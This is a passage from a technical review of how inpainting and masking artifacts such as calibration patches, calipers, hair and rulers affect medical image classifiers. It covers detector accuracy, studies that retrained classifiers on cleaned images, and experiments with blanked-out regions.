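Newer generators leave a somewhat weaker trace, but it is still a strong signal. The same detector's accuracy was 95% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 92% for SDXL and 88% for FLUX.1, whose autoencoder stores 16 numbers per block instead of four. Accuracy was 55% for RePaint, but that method took about nine minutes to fill one small image and usually needs separate training for each kind of picture.

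### Restoring the original background

The obvious repair is to copy the original pixels back outside the mask after inpainting. This is worth doing in any cleaned dataset because it also preserves real detail that a diagnosis may depend on. In the benchmark, it reduced a standard measure of visible difference from the original photograph by about half to two-thirds.

The copying has to be exact. When the autoencoder's noise was replaced with simulated sensor noise, the Corvi2023 detector still reached 83% accuracy. A blend like Echo-DM's, which keeps a little generated content in the background, does not guarantee a match either.

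Copying the original pixels back exactly can also restore an unwanted cue: the camera sensor's fixed noise pattern, which the autoencoder destroys. If one clinic's camera took most of the benign photographs, that pattern is a dataset artifact. Passing every image through the same autoencoder, whether or not it had a patch, might weaken the pattern and would also keep the autoencoder's own traces from distinguishing the classes. However, every image would lose some real detail.

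Restoring an inpainted image's background leaves the generated fill in place, and networks can learn to detect it. Four ordinary image classifiers trained to separate restored images from real photographs reached 63% to 75% accuracy, compared with 82% to 98% when trained and tested on images with unrestored backgrounds. The best classifier on restored images had an AUC of 0.89, which suggests a better threshold would have raised its accuracy above 75%. B-Free, a detector designed with inpainting in mind, reached 85% accuracy after extra training on restored images.

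Larger holes make inpainting easier to detect. Before this extra training, B-Free detected 99% of restored images when the hole covered more than 40% of the picture, but only 51% when it covered less than 5%. A caliper cross would fall in the smallest group, while a large calibration patch could leave a much more noticeable fill.

This 51%, which the paper describes as chance level, is a problem for dataset cleaning because B-Free wrongly flagged only about 2% or 3% of real photographs. A flag was roughly 20 times as likely on an image with a small fill as on an untouched one. Corvi2023, whose overall accuracy on restored images was only 55%, still flagged 11% of them and 1% of real photographs. If a classifier flagged filled and unfilled ISIC images at Corvi2023's rates, a flag would be between five and six times as likely on a benign image as on a malignant one. The classifier would flag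 few images, but nearly all of them would be benign.

Pasting a fill into an untouched background also creates a contrast between two kinds of noise. In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested eight programs that try to mark the altered pixels in an image. Their collection contains 271,788 edited images, some with the fill pasted into the original photograph and others with the whole picture regenerated. They scored the programs by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a program marks most of the altered pixels and few others.

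The program CAT-Net scored 0.89 on pasted fills and 0.02 on regenerated pictures. Two others scored 0.75 and 0.64 on pasted fills, and 0.14 and 0.13 on regenerated pictures. The remaining five did badly on both. Regeneration gives the whole picture similar noise, so the contrast at the edge of the hole disappears. Restoring the background therefore replaces a trace that covers the whole image with one confined to the hole and its edge.

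This result differs from Corvi2023's poor performance on restored images because the two programs detect different things. CAT-Net detects regions that don't match their surroundings. Corvi2023 classifies the picture as a whole, so untouched pixels dilute the evidence from a small fill. When given only the filled region, Corvi2023 was about 75% accurate, with or without restoration. A diagnostic classifier also classifies the whole picture, so the results of the four ordinary classifiers are probably a better guide than CAT-Net's score to what it might learn.

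Training helps with regenerated pictures too. When Mareen and colleagues trained two of the programs further on such images, the programs' scores rose from 0.14 and 0.13 to 0.78 and 0.74. The improvement did not transfer well between generators. A program trained on FLUX.1 images scored up to 0.89 on other FLUX.1 images, but no more than 0.20 on images from two versions of Stable Diffusion.

Poor transfer between generators is a serious problem for forgery detection, because investigators can't know which generator a forger used. But a model trained on a cleaned dataset can still exploit the traces, because one tool usually makes all the fills and the test images come from the same pipeline. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos base their detector on the consistent fingerprint shared by regions that the same generator filled. Changing the shape of the holes may not help much, because *End4* (2025),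 a detector trained specifically on diffusion inpainting, remained accurate on mask shapes it had not seen.

### Signals hidden by translation networks

Some artifact removers redraw the whole image without using a mask. Their output can contain a trace unrelated to the quality of the fill, because certain training methods reward a network for hiding a record of what it removed.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found this in CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two kinds of picture without matched pairs. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Two further networks push the results to look realistic. The training also penalizes

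‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

so a picture translated there and back should return to its original state.

In one example, a photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots, but the map showed the same area as solid grey. G still put the dots back in the right places when it reconstructed the photograph from the map, so the map had to contain that information. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's local contrast, they found faint, fine-grained variation in areas that had looked empty.

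The signal was also spread out. Adding a tree to a photograph of a field changed the map far beyond the tree. The signal was fragile too. Random noise with a standard deviation of three brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction.

F could also be trained to remove calipers from ultrasound images, and G to add them. Many arrangements of calipers correspond to the same clean image, but the penalty requires G to put each cross back where it was. The easiest way to satisfy the penalty is for F to hide the positions in the supposedly clean image. This hidden signal could preserve the shortcut that the calipers provided.

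Chu and colleagues did not study artifact removal or train a classifier on the translated images, and a classifier might fail to decode a signal that F and G learned to share. The risk also depends on the training method. Training a network only to match a known clean image does not encourage hidden signals, because any extra signal would increase the error. JPEG compression might remove much of a hidden signal, but some of it could still be readable even when G can no longer rebuild the photograph.

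### Detectability as a limit on harm

A detector is trained to find every fill, while a diagnostic classifier benefits only from fills that correlate with the label. The best possible detector therefore sets an upper limit on what a classifier could gain from the fills.

Given equal numbers of cleaned and untouched images, the highest accuracy that any detector can reach is

½ + ½ · TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two groups are. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a TV of about 0.5.

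In the ISIC example, 46.5% of the benign images contain fills and none of the malignant ones do. If the images are otherwise alike, the fills create a distance of only 0.465 · TV between the two classes. The best average of sensitivity and specificity that a classifier could get from the fills alone is then

½ + ½ · 0.465 · TV

This is 73% when the fills are perfectly detectable. It would be 62% if the best possible detector were 75% accurate, and the fills would be useless if that detector were 50% accurate.

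This limit applies to the best possible detector, and a real one may fall well short of it. The detector Corvi2023 was only 55% accurate on restored images, although networks trained on such images did much better. In *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) tested three detectors trained on wholly synthetic images but never on inpainted ones. All three were near chance when the inpainted area covered less than 5% of the image, and substantially better when it covered more than 20%.

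Their results also differed between generators, with a best AUC of 0.88 for LaMa, 0.49 for FLUX.1 and 0.46 for Adobe's Firefly. But the LaMa holes covered 56% of the picture on average, compared with 5.5% for the other two, so the difference does not show that the newer generators leave cleaner fills. A low score from a ready-made detector is therefore poor evidence that a cleaned dataset is safe. A better test is to train a detector on fills made with the same tool, in the same kind of image and with holes of the same size.

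Such a test can also err in the other direction, because the detector may learn something other than the fill. Mareen and colleagues trained a detector on images in which the generator had always replaced whole objects. When they gave it a picture in which the altered area was a random box over a background sign, it missed the box and marked an unaltered tennis racket.

A detector trained to tell cleaned ISIC images from images that never had a patch might learn that lesions photographed beside patches look smaller. Its accuracy would then make the fills seem easier to detect than they are. A researcher can avoid this problem with matched pairs, by inpainting patch-shaped areas in copies of photographs that never had a patch and training the detector to tell each copy from its original.

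## Classifiers retrained on cleaned images

A detector trained to find inpainted regions shows how much a diagnostic classifier could gain from them, but the classifier might never learn to use them. The direct test is to clean a training set, train a classifier on it and evaluate the classifier on new images.

A classifier that has learned "fill means benign" will do very well on test images that went through the same cleaning, because the fills are still on the benign lesions. Only images that break this pattern, such as a melanoma with a fill or a benign mole without one, will reveal the mistake.

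### Skin lesions with inpainted patches

In 2021, Nauta and colleagues ran this experiment on the ISIC archive. They set aside 20% of the images for testing and used two copies of VGG16, a standard image network, with identical settings. They trained the original model on the unaltered photographs and the retrained model on the same photographs with the coloured patches inpainted. In both models, they froze the layers that extract visual features, which had been pretrained on everyday pictures, and adjusted only the final classification layers.

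They then edited the test images by inpainting the patches in benign photographs and pasting patches cut from benign photographs next to malignant lesions. They dropped images in which the pasted patch overlapped the lesion, leaving 361 of the 492 malignant images. As a control, they inpainted random ellipses in images that had never had a patch.

| Test images | Measure | Original model | Retrained model |
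|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with their real patches | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| The same images, patches inpainted | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Benign, never had a patch | Specificity | 0.537 | 0.586 |
| The same images, random area inpainted | Specificity | 0.559 | 0.632 |
| All malignant images | Sensitivity | 0.902 | 0.868 |
| The same images, random area inpainted | Sensitivity | 0.870 | 0.793 |
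| The 361 malignant images kept for pasting | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| The same images, patch pasted in | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |

The original model clearly used the patches. Inpainting them raised its estimated probability of cancer in 99.7% of the benign images that had one, by 0.27 on average, and 21.1% of the predictions crossed the threshold. Pasting a patch beside malignant lesions made the model miss about four in five cancers.

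Retraining removed most of this dependence. Inpainting the patches in benign test images changed only 0.6% of the retrained model's predictions. But the model still detected only about half of the cancers when a patch was pasted beside the lesion.

That last result is odd, because the retrained model had supposedly never seen a patch. To check whether the pasted patches were hiding something important, Nauta and colleagues inpainted the same areas instead. The large drops in probability disappeared, so the patches themselves were responsible. Nauta and colleagues suggest that a patch is so unlike anything in the cleaned training set that the model's output becomes unreliable. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) warns more generally that a classifier trained on debiased images may fail on the original ones because the two kinds of image differ too much.

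Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the direction of the errors. The retrained model's probability of cancer fell in 93.4% of the images with a pasted patch. An unfamiliar object might happen to push a network the same way nearly every time, but it's also possible that the model had seen parts of patches during training. If a few of the widened masks still left a coloured rim, the training set contained faint patches, all on benign lesions. A real patch would then be a stronger version of a cue the model had already learned. Nauta and colleagues did not test this, though it would be fairly easy to do by retraining with much wider masks.

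In either case, a clinic using the retrained model would have to keep patches out of its photographs or inpaint them before each diagnosis.

Retraining also did little for images without patches. The average of sensitivity and specificity on these images was 0.720 for the original model and 0.727 for the retrained one, mostly reflecting somewhat lower sensitivity and higher specificity. The two models' predictions for them correlated at 0.95 or higher. Retraining therefore helped almost only on images with patches, at least for this network.

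### Did the retrained model learn the fills?

Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that they "may just be replacing one confounder in the data" with another, since a model could learn to associate inpainted regions with benign lesions.

The researchers found little evidence that the retrained model used inpainted fills as a cue. When they inpainted random areas of patch-free images, most predictions barely changed. Predictions did shift slightly toward benign, but so did those of the original model, which was trained on images without fills. Many of the largest drops in predicted malignancy came from fills that covered part of the lesion. A few came from fills that erased a ruler. Rulers appear more often beside malignant lesions in this archive, so the model may use them as a shortcut too.

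Their table allows a less comfortable reading, in which the retrained model treats a fill as evidence that a mole is benign. The original model's response to random fills is a fair measure of the harm that fills do just by covering things up. Its sensitivity fell by 3.2 percentage points and its specificity rose by 2.2. The retrained model's sensitivity fell by 7.5 points and its specificity rose by 4.6. Both changes were more than twice as large, and both fit this reading, since the model flagged fewer cancers and cleared more harmless moles. Of the 492 malignant test images, random inpainting made the retrained model miss about 37 more and the original model about 16 more.

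It is unclear whether the difference of 21 cancers is meaningful. Nauta and colleagues did not test it for significance, which would require the number of predictions that changed in each direction for each model. They also report only one model of each kind, and results can vary a lot between training runs. When Tinauer and colleagues repeatedly retrained their brain-scan classifier on whole-head images, changing the data split and the starting weights, 95% of the accuracies fell between 61% and 83%.

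The threshold also complicates the result. The retrained model flags fewer images overall, so more of its malignant cases may score just above 0.4, where a small change in score can change the classification. The results are consistent with a weak link between fills and benign lesions, but they don't establish one. Even if the link accounts for the whole effect, that effect is far smaller than the original shortcut's, where pasting in a patch lowered sensitivity by 69.5 points.

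Removing the patch makes almost no difference to the retrained model, which has a specificity of 0.993 on inpainted patches, but a model that had learned to recognize the fills would get the same score. The retrained model had trained on thousands of images with the same kind of fill in the same kinds of places, all of them benign.

Comparing these images with benign ones that never had a patch makes the score look more suspicious. The original model's specificity was already 25 points higher on the inpainted images, perhaps because they show easier lesions, but the retrained model's is 41 points higher. Part of the increase may come from where the threshold falls, and part from legitimate features of easy lesions that the original model didn't need to learn while it had the patches. If these don't explain the whole increase, retraining must have taught the model to recognize the formerly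 patched images by some other cue, such as the fill, leftover colour or the smaller scale of the lesions.

*What is Missing?* (2026), which applies an explanation penalty to these patches, treats the absence of a patch as a possible shortcut too, since a model can associate it with cancer. A model could also associate a missing fill with cancer, which would help explain why the retrained model still classified only 58.6% of the never-patched benign images as benign.

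The best evidence against a strong fill shortcut is the check on pasted patches described above. Nauta and colleagues added patch-shaped fills to images of malignant lesions, in places where a patch could plausibly be. If the retrained model had firmly learned that such a fill means benign, its predicted probability of cancer should have dropped sharply, but it stayed close to the value for the unedited image. They graph the probabilities but don't report sensitivity, so sensitivity could still have dropped by a few points.

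This check makes it unlikely that the model relied heavily on the texture of the fills or on mask geometry. It can't rule out reliance on leftover patch colour, because malignant images that never had a patch contain none. The model could also have used co-occurring cues.

Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated classifier might learn to exploit the fills. They trained only the last layers of their network, which can recombine existing features but can't create a new filter for, say, skin that lacks its usual grain. The frozen features came from a network trained to name everyday objects, a task where such a difference hardly matters. Their result is therefore weak evidence that a fully trained network would ignore the fills.

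### Six ways of cleaning fetal ultrasound

In 2023, Mikolaj and colleagues ran a larger comparison with repeated training and better-chosen test images. Their classifier sorted third-trimester scans into four categories: the standard measurement views of the head, abdomen and femur, and everything else. The text and calipers on a scan often reveal its category.

The study trained EfficientNet-B3 on 2,830 images, all with markings, first using the raw images and then using versions cleaned by each of the six methods described earlier. It repeated everything ten times with different draws of training and validation images. The three test sets were 423 marked images and 391 unmarked images from the same national screening programme, and 9,056 unmarked images from another country.

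In a second setup, 23% of the training images were naturally unmarked and the rest had markings to remove. The table gives the average accuracy on the unmarked test images in both setups.

| Cleaning method | Same programme, marked training images only | Other country, marked training images only | Same programme, mixed training images | Other country, mixed training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
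| None | 85.6% | 80.5% | 87.4% | 84.7% |
| Black boxes | 91.7% | 79.2% | 92.5% | 80.9% |
| Noise | 92.9% | 80.6% | 93.5% | 82.9% |
| Interpolation | 93.7% | 80.3% | 94.6% | 82.8% |
| Fast marching | 93.8% | 80.8% | 94.5% | 83.1% |
| GAN | 92.7% | 80.4% | 93.6% | 83.0% |
| U-Net | 93.8% | 79.4% | 94.7% | 81.3% |

Without cleaning, the classifier got 97.0% of the marked images right but only 85.6% of the unmarked ones from the same programme. Every cleaning method significantly improved accuracy on the unmarked images (p < 0.001 for each), and the best methods cut the error rate on those images from 14.4% to 6.2%. Accuracy on the marked images stayed around 96%, and no method changed it significantly.

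This is better evidence than a high score on cleaned images, because the unmarked test images contain neither calipers nor fills. A classifier that had switched from relying on calipers to relying on fills could not have used either shortcut on them.

However, Mikolaj's fills carried less information about the class than those in the ISIC images. In the first setup, every training image had markings, whatever it showed, so every cleaned image had fills. A model could not use the presence of a fill to distinguish a head from a femur, only the layout of the fills and any remains of the letters and crosses. In the ISIC archive, the presence of a fill alone identifies an image as benign. The success with ultrasound is therefore not enough to determine what happens when only one class has been edited.

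The results suggest that layout matters somewhat. Black boxes leave the positions of the calipers visible, and they gave the smallest improvement. Mikolaj and colleagues compared each method only with the uncleaned baseline, but the same kind of t-test, applied to their published averages and standard deviations, gives a p-value of about 0.003 for black boxes against fast marching in the first setup and about 0.03 in the second. The classifier may have learned to use the arrangement of the boxes. It may also have performed worse because the boxes cover more of the anatomy than the thin markings do. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

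Even so, black boxes achieved about three quarters of the best method's improvement. The boxes left a clearly visible trace, but it was apparently much less useful to this classifier than the original text and calipers.

More elaborate fills brought no further benefit. The GAN did slightly worse than bilinear interpolation, and the U-Net did about as well, which is unsurprising because it was trained on interpolated images. Mikolaj and colleagues suggest that redrawing the entire image hurt their networks' performance, while the simple methods changed only the marked pixels. They add that a network may fill the holes with a generic texture, while the simple methods use the texture next to each hole.

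### Image quality and the remaining gap

Cleaning did not fully close the accuracy gap between marked and unmarked images. With fast marching, accuracy was 96.7% on marked images and 93.8% on unmarked ones. The remaining gap of about three points could mean that the classifier still uses traces of the markings as a shortcut.

Mikolaj and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the unmarked images were of lower quality. On a quality scale from 0 to 10, marked test images of the head averaged 3.8 and unmarked ones 2.9. The averages were 3.2 and 2.5 for images of the abdomen, and 5.1 and 4.5 for images of the femur. Blurrier or badly angled images are harder to classify, even for a model that ignores markings.

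Image quality probably explains some of the original 11-point gap too. It can't explain the improvement from cleaning, because the cleaned and uncleaned models were tested on the same unmarked images. But it makes it unclear how much of the remaining three-point gap comes from traces left by cleaning and how much from poor image quality. Comparing marked and unmarked images with similar quality scores would help, and comparing the same frame with and without its markings would be better still.

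Wang and colleagues collected such pairs of marked and clean images for Echo-DM, using several makes of scanner and many parts of the body. They trained models for an ultrasound detection task on marked images, on images cleaned by Echo-DM and on clean images, and tested them all on the same clean images. They report that cleaning closed much of the performance gap between training on marked images and training on clean ones. If the three training sets contain the same frames, as the pairs would allow, then image quality can't explain the remaining gap, which would have to come from traces of the markings or from tissue that Echo-DM restored imperfectly.

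### Why accuracy abroad did not improve

Mikolaj's cleaning did not clearly improve accuracy on the images from the other country. In the first setup, accuracy on them was 80.5% without cleaning and between 79.2% and 80.8% with it. In the second, all six methods gave lower accuracy than no cleaning. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the drop was significant for black boxes (p = 0.013) and the U-Net (p = 0.011).

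Those two drops are weak evidence. With six comparisons against one baseline, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. Neither drop meets it, though the improvements on the internal images easily do. The six drops also aren't independent evidence, because a baseline that scored high by chance would produce all of them.

The lack of improvement on the foreign images is more puzzling. They have no markings, so a classifier that depended on markings should have performed poorly on them, and retraining on cleaned images should have helped. Other differences between the datasets may have outweighed this effect. The foreign set includes second-trimester scans, which the training data lacked, and its "other" category probably contains a different mix of views.

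That category could also hide an improvement, because it makes up 47% of the foreign images but only 10% of the unmarked internal ones. If the classifier trained on uncleaned images tends to answer "other" when it finds no calipers, it would get many internal images wrong and many foreign ones right. Cleaning would remove this tendency, but losses in the "other" category could then cancel out the gains on heads and femurs in the foreign images. Accuracy for each category would show whether this happened, but Mikolaj and colleagues give only the overall figures.

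In the second setup, including a modest share of naturally unmarked images raised the accuracy of the classifier trained without cleaning only from 85.6% to 87.4% on unmarked internal images, while cleaning added at least five more points. On the foreign images, however, including the unmarked images raised accuracy by about four points, more than any cleaning method did.

### Cleaning with diffusion models

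Erasing annotations is now routine in ultrasound research. *USF-MAE* (2025) detects text with character-recognition software and coloured marks by their colour, then inpaints both before training. *Self-Supervised Ultrasound Representation Learning for Renal Anomaly Prediction in Prenatal Imaging* (2025) describes removing coloured overlays from fetal scans to prevent "inadvertent leakage of class-specific indicators", then checking each image manually. This check can catch a caliper mark left in the image, but people are poor at noticing convincing inpainting.

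Diffusion models have made the fills look better, but fewer retraining experiments have used them. Mangussi and colleagues found 18 studies that use diffusion inpainting to remove artifacts from medical images. The results they list include mean absolute error and peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measure how closely the repaired image matches a reference. Neither metric measures what a classifier would learn from the repaired images if the repairs correlated with the label.

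*MaskMedPaint* (Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi, 2024) retrains a classifier on original images together with copies altered by diffusion. The method leaves the lesion unchanged and has Stable Diffusion repaint everything around it to match the style of images from the place where the classifier will be used. For skin lesions, the study used a subset of the 2018 ISIC data built so that surgical rulers appear mostly with melanoma, and a target set in which that link does not hold.

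A classifier trained on the original images alone was 93.0% accurate on data like its training set and 14.6% accurate on the target set. Guessing between benign and malignant would do much better than 14.6%, so the classifier must have relied on the rulers, which led to the wrong answer most of the time. Adding the repainted images raised target accuracy to 34.4%, a real improvement but still worse than guessing. Blanking out the background instead gave 38.5%, which is not clearly different from 34.4% given the margins of error. A reference classifier trained on a larger set with artifact annotations reached 74.2%.

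Jin and colleagues also counted the rulers, using a separate classifier that detected them with 98.5% accuracy. The repainting added rulers to 39.3% of the benign images and removed them from 46.9% of the malignant ones. If every malignant original had a ruler, no benign original did, and each original had one repainted copy, 77% of the malignant images and 20% of the benign ones in the combined training set would show a ruler. Rulers would still be almost four times as common in malignant images, so they would still help the classifier predict malignancy.

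Another weakness of their procedure is that the text prompt for each repainting includes the diagnosis, and the diffusion model had earlier learned from labelled images in which rulers were associated with melanoma. Because the editor has access to the label, the data-processing inequality doesn't apply, and the editor may paint different backgrounds for the two classes. Jin and colleagues did not check for this, for example by training a classifier on the repainted backgrounds alone, with the lesions covered.

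When chest X-ray classifiers were trained on one American collection and tested on another, the same method raised the AUC from 0.490 to 0.546, which is barely better than chance.

### Hair removal in dermoscopy

Dermatology researchers remove hair more routinely than any other artifact. Unlike calibration patches, hair occurs with every diagnosis and often lies across the lesion. Hair-removal experiments are therefore better tests of whether inpainting damages useful detail than of whether it creates a shortcut.

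The usual tool for removing hair from skin images is DullRazor, which finds thin dark structures on a lighter background, masks them and fills them in from the surrounding pixels. *SkinGenBench* (2025) uses it on ruler marks as well as hair, and *DM–AHR* removes hair with a diffusion model instead.

The most careful recent test found that training on cleaned images hurts performance. In *Less Is More*, Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to outline skin lesions and sort them into seven diagnoses, using 10,013 images from the HAM10000 collection. Many lesions appear in several photographs, and an existing split had put images of 765 lesions in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The team made a new split that kept all images of each lesion in the same set.

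They scored the diagnoses by macro-F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each of the seven diagnoses and averages the results, so that rare diseases count as much as common moles. The average over three training runs fell from 0.692 with raw images to 0.636 when they applied DullRazor, filled the gaps with Telea's method and increased the local contrast. A single run with hair removal alone scored 0.644, against 0.680 for the matching run on raw images.

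The test images were cleaned in the same way as the training images, so unfamiliar images don't explain the drop. The drop also suggests that the fills offered no great advantage as a shortcut, because a usable trace would have been present in both sets and should have raised the score. More likely, the cleaning destroyed useful detail. Many moles contain a brown network of thin dark lines, which a hair detector could easily mistake for hair.

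The evidence for hair removal alone is weak, though. The difference of 0.036 comes from one run of each kind, and the raw-image scores had a standard deviation of 0.020 between runs. Truong and colleagues treat such differences only as indications.

Other researchers favour removing hair. Shahzaib, Siddiqui and colleagues, in *Hair removal and lesion segmentation of dermoscopic images*, argue that hair obscures features of the lesion and can lead to diagnostic errors. Bansal and Sundaramurthy (2025), in *Integrated convolutional neural network for skin cancer classification*, found that hair and noise over a lesion lowered accuracy, and that restoring the affected pixels improved it notably. This suggests repairing an image can recover useful detail, but it doesn't show whether a classifier could use the restored pixels as a shortcut.

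*The effect of hair removal and filtering on melanoma detection* (Quishpe-Usca, 2024) compared hair removal combined with four kinds of image filter. The best combination reached 91.3% accuracy, but the paper lists the similarity of the results as a notable limitation. The images came from HAM10000 and two ISIC collections, one of which already includes HAM10000, so near-duplicates could have ended up in both training and test data, a problem Truong and colleagues took care to avoid.

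Part of the disagreement may come from how much hair the images contain. Removing a few stray hairs could destroy more detail than it recovers, but removing a dense covering could be worthwhile.

Rulers, ink and dark corners would better test whether classifiers use inpainted areas as shortcuts, because these artifacts can be much more common with one diagnosis than another. Researchers could use the masks that Wegley and colleagues released in 2026 to repeat Nauta's experiment on all three. Dark corners appear in 36% of the 2019 ISIC images. Wegley and colleagues plan to use the masks for their own melanoma detector, but in their paper they describe only the masks and do not train a classifier on cleaned images.

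## What survives when whole regions are blanked out or cropped

Even a flawless fill changes only the pixels under the mask, so the rest of the photograph may still reveal which images had the artifact. To measure how much it reveals, several groups have deleted far more than a sticker or a ruler. Some have deleted the lesion or organ needed for the diagnosis, then trained new networks on what remained.

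### Skin lesions behind black boxes

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, made three versions of 2,594 ISIC photographs, each hiding more than the last. In the first, they blackened the lesion but left its outline visible. In the second, they covered the outline with a black rectangle. In the third, they enlarged every rectangle to at least 250×250 pixels in a 299×299 image, which is 70% of the picture. The rectangle covered less if the lesion was off-centre and part of the rectangle fell outside the frame. They trained networks to diagnose the lesions in each version and tested them on images altered in the same way.

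A follow-up by Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the experiment but replaced every pixel outside the lesion with the matching pixel of the average training image, so all the photographs had the same background. The table gives the AUC for each version.

| Lesion | Original background | Averaged background |
|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 0.863 | 0.815 |
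| Blackened, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Behind a box that just covers it | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Behind a box covering about 70% of the image or more | 0.711 | 0.598 |

As a control, the 2019 study also trained a network on completely black images, which gave an AUC of 0.50.

The AUC of 0.711, reached with the lesions hidden, is higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists achieved in a separate benchmark with the lesions visible. The comparison is unfair to the dermatologists, because they judged a different set of 100 images and had not trained on thousands of photographs from the same archive.

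The averaged backgrounds help to explain the AUC of 0.711. The box hides the lesion and the average hides everything else, so only the box should differ between images. The remaining AUC of 0.598 therefore probably reflects the size and position of the box. The largest boxes exceed 250 pixels only for large lesions, melanomas tend to be larger than moles, and each box is centred on its lesion. With close-fitting boxes, which show the size of every lesion, the AUC was 0.670.

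The strip of skin around the largest boxes accounts for the rise from 0.598 to 0.711. Bissoto and colleagues attribute this to dataset bias, because the strip contains nothing that the usual medical checklists score. Some of what it shows could still be medically relevant, since sun-damaged skin is more common in people at risk of melanoma.

The cues also worked on other data. Networks trained on ISIC images and tested on 872 photographs from a teaching collection, the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, had an AUC of 0.715 with the largest boxes. A shortcut peculiar to ISIC should have failed on the Atlas, so either the two collections were photographed in similar ways or part of the signal is real. With averaged backgrounds the AUC was 0.641, so the size and position of the boxes were also predictive on the Atlas.

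### Many weak cues or invisible ones

To find the cues responsible, Bissoto and colleagues hand-labelled seven kinds of artifact: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. None correlated more than modestly with malignancy.

Separate classifiers could detect these artifacts even when a box hid 90% of the pixels, with AUCs between 0.713 for gel bubbles and 0.979 for patches. Patches lie near the edge of the frame, so a box over the lesion barely hides them. Some of this ability was specific to the archive. The ink classifier scored 0.814 on boxed images from ISIC and 0.501 on those from the Atlas.

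Bissoto and colleagues offer two explanations for how a network can diagnose hidden lesions when no single artifact says much about the diagnosis. One is that it adds up many weak cues. Suppose there are n independent cues of equal strength, each with the same bell-shaped spread in both classes. Then

Φ⁻¹(AUC of all cues together) = √n · Φ⁻¹(AUC of one cue)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Seven cues with an AUC of only 0.58 each would reach 0.70 together. Real artifacts are either present or absent and often occur together, so this is a rough guide, but an AUC of 0.711 clearly doesn't require a strong cue.

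The other explanation is that the important cues are invisible to people, such as small differences in equipment or procedure between clinics. Bissoto and colleagues think this is more likely, though they note that both explanations could be true. Testing a classifier given only the seven hand-made labels would help decide between them. If its AUC came close to 0.71, the visible artifacts would be enough to explain the result.

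Both explanations limit what inpainting can do. In the example with seven equal cues, perfectly erasing one would lower the AUC only from 0.70 to 0.69. If the cues are invisible, nobody can draw a mask around them.

The 2020 study also contains an example of a co-occurring cue. Bissoto and colleagues checked which images a network trained on boxed images with averaged backgrounds represented as most similar to a photograph with a patch. Although every patch was hidden, the network grouped photographs with patches together, apparently because they all had the lesion in the left part of the frame. Perhaps the photographer had moved the camera to make room for the patch. The researchers chose the example by hand, so it doesn't show how common the effect is, but even removing the patches perfectly would leave those lesions off-centre.

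Bissoto and colleagues also tested whether averaging the background stops models from using shortcuts. They built training and test sets in which the artifacts went with opposite diagnoses, so that a model relying on them would do badly. Averaging the background raised the AUC from 0.447 to 0.624 for a small network, ResNet18, but only from 0.526 to 0.558 for the larger Inceptionv4. On ordinary photographs from the Atlas, it lowered the AUC from 0.722 to 0.705 for ResNet18 and from 0.785 to 0.724 for Inceptionv4. The mixed results are partly because hair, bubbles and rulers often lie on top of the lesion, where averaging the background doesn't remove them. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that bias has to be removed from a network's features rather than from the pixels, although the adversarial training they tried for this also had mixed results.

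### People erased from photographs

Some attempts to make image models fairer cover up the people in the training photographs so that a model can't learn from their gender. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested how much gender information this hides. They used COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, with gender labels taken from the captions. These labels record how others perceived a person's gender, not how that person identifies. They hid different parts of the photographs and each time trained a new classifier to predict the label.

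| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.934 |
| Person on a black background | 0.927 |
| Scene, with the person's exact shape covered | 0.796 |
| White silhouette on black | 0.748 |
| Scene, with a rectangle over the person | 0.708 |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 0.648 |
| White rectangle on black | 0.580 |
| Average red, green and blue values | 0.580 |

The white rectangle conveys only the mask's size, shape and position. A model can still use it to predict the gender label because people labelled female filled 18% of the picture on average, compared with 13% for people labelled male. Location mattered much less, and the centre of the rectangle alone gave an AUC of 0.515.

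Covering the person's exact shape left more information than covering them with a rectangle. The exact mask preserves the silhouette, which can show hair and clothing. The rectangle also hides things beside the person, such as a handbag or skateboard, so shape may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason to prefer a coarse mask when an artifact's shape is informative, though it removes more of the picture.

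The three average colour values are harder to remove. Meister and colleagues suggest these values help distinguish photographs of men from those of women because many of the men's show grassy sports fields, while many of the women's are close-ups of people with lighter skin. In a second collection, OpenImages, colour gave an AUC of 0.591.

Their experiments with objects are good evidence that weak cues add up. A simple classifier given only a list of which of 80 kinds of object appeared in the photograph had an AUC of 0.754. The AUC fell to 0.668 with 30 kinds chosen at random, and to 0.580 with 10.

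Meister and colleagues also examined a network trained to blot out whatever reveals gender. They emphasize that 76.8% of the pixels it removed came from the background, and use this to argue against trying to hide gender from models. Most of any photograph is background, however, which makes the figure less surprising. If people fill 13% to 18% of the frame, as in the COCO training set, the network removed a larger share of the person than of the background. It still blotted out about a fifth of the background on average, and that part may contain objects that a model needs to recognize.

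### Chest X-rays without lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers built training sets from COVID X-rays in one collection and healthy or pneumonia X-rays in others. A model could then predict the diagnosis from any sign of which collection an X-ray came from.

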